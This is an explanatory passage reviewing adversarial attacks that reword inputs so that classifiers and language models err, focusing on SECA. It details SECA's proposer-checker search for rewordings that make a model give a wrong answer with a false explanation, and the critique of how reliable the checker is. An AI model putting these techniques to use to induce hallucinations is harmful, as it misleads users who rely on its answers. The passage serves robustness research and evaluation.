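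*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) reports that an attacker must know the relations between features to produce valid records, but doesn't need to know the model's design or training data. Training on adversarial records that broke the rules was still enough to defend against attacks that obeyed them.

A computer can check these rules exactly, so a search can't find an input that breaks a rule and still passes. The list of rules can still be incomplete, since the researchers wrote it by studying the data. An input can also obey every rule and have a different true label from the original. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 bound of 0.5 lets an attacker cut the loan amount by half its range. The smaller loan may deserve approval, in which case the model's new answer is correct.

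### Similarity thresholds for text

There is no complete list of rules for when two sentences mean the same thing, so early attacks on text classifiers measured similarity numerically. An encoder turns each word or sentence into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures their similarity. A cosine of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. The attack TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), replaces words with near-synonyms whose similarity exceeds a threshold until the classifier's predicted label changes.

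In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found that the thresholds were too loose. In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, which is arguably correct for the new text.

Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of at least 4. TextFooler scored 3.28 and an earlier attack, GeneticAttack, scored 2.70. People in TextFooler's own study had instead judged whether two sentences were similar. Morris and colleagues object to that question because people may say yes to sentences with different meanings if only a few words differ.

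They then used human ratings to choose new thresholds, 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. They kept the same search method. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against BERT, a language model trained here to classify text.

| Task | Original thresholds | Strict thresholds | Strict, but no word threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
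| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| SNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MNLI (the same, more varied texts) | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% |

Most of the original successes thus depended on word swaps that the strict word threshold rules out. Under the new thresholds, the average rating rose to 4.06 on IMDB and 4.18 on the short reviews, but on Yelp it was 3.94, still just under the minimum.

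The comparison also showed that TextFooler had reported more successes than GeneticAttack because its conditions were looser. With equal thresholds, GeneticAttack's search did slightly better on the short reviews, at 12.0% against 10.6%, but it used about 4,400 queries per text where TextFooler used 27.

The low success rates don't show that BERT is robust to rewording in general, because a strict threshold on single words also excludes good paraphrases that restructure the whole sentence. Morris and colleagues leave open how BERT would perform on those. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) keeps an automatic threshold but also reports a "real" success rate, which counts only the examples that people judge to have kept their meaning.

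### SECA: rewording a question until the answer is wrong

Cosine similarity can also be high between questions with different answers, such as solving 24 = 2p for p and solving 24 = 3p for p. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the similarity threshold with a yes/no test. Its attack rewords a multiple-choice question so that a language model picks a wrong option and defends it with a false explanation. A hallucination is a false statement of this kind, or one that misrepresents the user's input.

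Let x₀ be the original question and y* the wrong option that the model finds most likely. The problem is to

maximise log P(y* | x) subject to SE(x, x₀) = 1 and x being natural text.

SE is the output of a second language model, the checker. The checker returns 1 only if the two questions imply each other, have the same meaning and have the same correct answer, and if the new question leaves out nothing essential and adds no information beyond the original and the answer options. The input distance is 1 − SE, so it is either 0 or 1. Every rewording that passes is at distance 0 from the original, so a minimum distance or a curve of success against the bound would have no meaning.

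The model's predicted distribution p assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. For a one-hot target, which puts all the probability on the token "B", the Kullback–Leibler divergence from target to prediction is −log p_B, so maximising the objective, log p_B, minimises this output distance. Raising p_B from 0.01 to 0.60, for example, lowers the divergence from 4.61 to 0.51. The same argument applies to a longer answer, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

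SECA keeps the three best questions found so far and repeats these steps:

1. A small, cheap language model, the proposer, writes three rewordings of each question. Its instructions vary at random so that the rewordings differ.
2. The attack discards every rewording that doesn't raise log P(y* | x) above the best value so far.
3. The checker, a stronger model, compares the remaining ones with x₀ and discards those that fail.
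4. The three questions with the highest log-probability go on to the next round.

If the checker is reliable, small shifts in meaning can't add up unnoticed over many rounds, because it always compares with the original question. The search is meant to stop early once the log-probability passes a threshold, which would act as a bound δ_c. But the published threshold is 1.0, which neither a probability nor its logarithm can exceed, so presumably every search ran for the full 30 rounds.

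The checker doesn't test whether the text reads naturally. Liang and colleagues count everything the proposer writes as natural, and afterwards measure its perplexity using another language model, GPT-2. Perplexity is low when the text is easy for the model to predict.

### How often SECA succeeded

The tests used 347 questions in 16 subjects from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions. Liang and colleagues kept only questions for which every target model gave the correct option the highest probability. They then sampled 30 answers to each question and counted a success if at least one answer contained a wrong option and an explanation that GPT-4.1 classified as false or unfaithful to the question.

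An attack looks strong when it is allowed thirty attempts, so the table also gives the rate for a single answer. The figures are averages of the paper's results for the 16 subjects.

| Target model | 30 answers, original question | 30 answers, reworded | One answer, original question | One answer, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 47% | 81% | 4% | 23% |
| Llama-3-8B | 56% | 83% | 7% | 29% |
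| Llama-2-13B | 11% | 47% | under 1% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7% | 33% | under 1% | 17% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 2% | 28% | 0% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 1% | 28% | under 1% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 5% | 35% | 1% | 25% |

GPT-4's 30-answer rate rose from 6% to 34% on about 100 of the questions. All these models are much weaker than today's best, and none reasons step by step before answering. Liang and colleagues leave reasoning models to future work.

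In one successful case, the question about 24 = 2p became "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" The model chose 8 and justified it with a false calculation.

The main comparison is with GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose which individual tokens to swap. On a subset of 218 questions, GCG succeeded in at most 10% of cases, and the checker rejected 96% to 98% of its questions. But GCG starts by adding a meaningless string that makes the target answer less likely, and it has no constraint that preserves the question's meaning. A better baseline would be random rewordings that pass the checker, which would show how much SECA's search adds to random rewording.

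### How far to trust the checker

SECA reports a meaning-violation rate of exactly zero on all three models in that comparison. This result was almost guaranteed, because the model that measures violations also removed the failing candidates during the search.

Comparing the checker with human judgement gives a better estimate. Two people judged pairs of questions that the checker had also classified. The checker accepted every pair that either person considered equivalent, but one person considered only 77% of the accepted pairs equivalent, and the other only 68%. The published figures fit a sample of 52 pairs in which the checker accepted 31, and one person rejected 7 of those 31 while the other rejected 10.

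If the same shares of SECA's final questions had changed meaning and we counted those as failures, the 30-answer success rate for GPT-4o-Mini would fall from 28% to about 20%, still far above the 1% for the original questions. For Llama-3-8B in the comparison with GCG, it would fall from 81% to between 55% and 63%, no better than the 64% for the original questions.

The true share could be higher, because the search selects for the checker's mistakes. If a rewording changes what the question asks, the "wrong" option may become a more reasonable answer and so more probable. Suppose, for example, that 10 of 100 rewordings change the meaning, and the checker accepts a quarter of those and all of the others. Suppose also that rewordings that change the meaning produce the target answer 80% of the time, and the others 10% of the time. Rewordings that change the meaning then make up 3% of what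 the checker accepts but 18% of the successes. A solver can exploit errors in LPIPS in the same way.

Some changes of meaning, however, are harmless. In one of the paper's examples, a question about the "wild progenitor" of maize becomes one about an "ancient" plant, then a "historical" one. The rewording drops "wild", but the correct option is very likely the same, so a model that now picks a different option has still made a mistake. Having people review only the successful questions, as is done for the "real" success rate, would show how many of them count.

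### Open-ended answers and a rubric

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) extends the approach to questions without answer options. The model receives a passage and must answer from it. The attacker can reword the question but not the passage, and succeeds if the answer is no longer faithful to the passage.

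An open-ended question has countless wrong answers, so there is no single target distribution to aim for. Sharma and colleagues replace it in two ways. If the attacker can see the model's probabilities, SECA maximises the log-probability of a fixed reply, "Unable to answer", which is again a one-hot target, though an arbitrary one. If the attacker sees only the text, a language model judges each answer by a rubric of five yes/no questions:

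- Does the passage support every important claim?
- Is the answer free of invented details?
- Is it free of contradictions with the passage?
- Does it admit uncertainty where the passage is incomplete?
- Are its summaries and inferences justified?

The search looks for the rewording whose answer scores worst on the rubric, and an answer counts as a hallucination if it gets even one "no". Many rewordings will tie because the score has only six possible values, so it guides the search much less than a log-probability would.

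The input condition requires a judge to find that each question implies the other. Attacks that swap single tokens generate too many candidates to judge each one, so they use a cosine threshold during the search and apply the judge only at the end. Sharma and colleagues varied that threshold for GCG on two small models. At thresholds from 0.75 to 0.95, GCG appeared to succeed in at least 92% of cases, but the judge rejected 85% to 100% of those successes. At 0.99, the judge rejected 60% to 67%, and 17% to 20% of the attacks survived. These rates seem to rest on about 15 questions each, but they agree with Morris and colleagues' finding that most successes under a loose threshold are questions with a different meaning.

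The table shows how often the text-only version of SECA made a commercial model unfaithful on questions it had first answered faithfully.

| Target model | Company filings (FailSafeQA) | General topics (ANAH-v2) | Deliberately false passages (FaithEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 16% | 14% | 47% |
| GPT-5-nano | 25% | 22% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 25% | 24% | 70% |
| GPT-5-chat | 16% | 10% | 57% |
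| MiniMax-M2.1 | 51% | 40% | 57% |

The paper reports a sample of 100 questions per dataset, but every accuracy it lists for these models is a multiple of 2%, which suggests the sample was 50. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little.

In FaithEval, the last column, the passage contradicts common knowledge, and a model that gives the true answer counts as hallucinating. One passage says that a contagious cancer of Tasmanian devils is not an infectious disease. After the rewording, MiniMax-M2.1 called it a transmissible cancer, which is true, so the attack counted as a success.

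Many of the other failures don't involve invented facts either. When the attack aimed for "Unable to answer", 56% of SECA's successes involved the model declining, hedging or claiming it lacked information, and only 6% involved unsupported content. For the text-only version, these shares were 23% and 11%, and faulty reasoning was the most common problem, at 29%. Declining is an error if the passage contains the answer, but it misleads a user less than an invented fact does.

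Some of the published successes are convincing. One question asked what would most likely happen after farmers drove the hawks away from their chickens. The passage reports fewer chicken diseases, but when the question was faithfully reworded, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite replied that it couldn't answer. Other rewordings clearly change the question. The question about Tasmanian devils originally asked for the best description of the disease, but the reworded version asked for a "specific, modern biological classification" of an organism. In a question about an earthquake, the "initial suspected cause" became the "leading theory", although the passage says that experts later changed their minds. One of GCG's successes changed the total number of shares to the "total number per share".

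Two people checked 150 randomly chosen examples using the judges' criteria. One agreed with 82% of the judge's decisions that two questions were equivalent, and the other with 89%. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.68 and 0.64 between each person and the judge. It was 0.63 between the two people, so they agreed with each other no better than with the judge.
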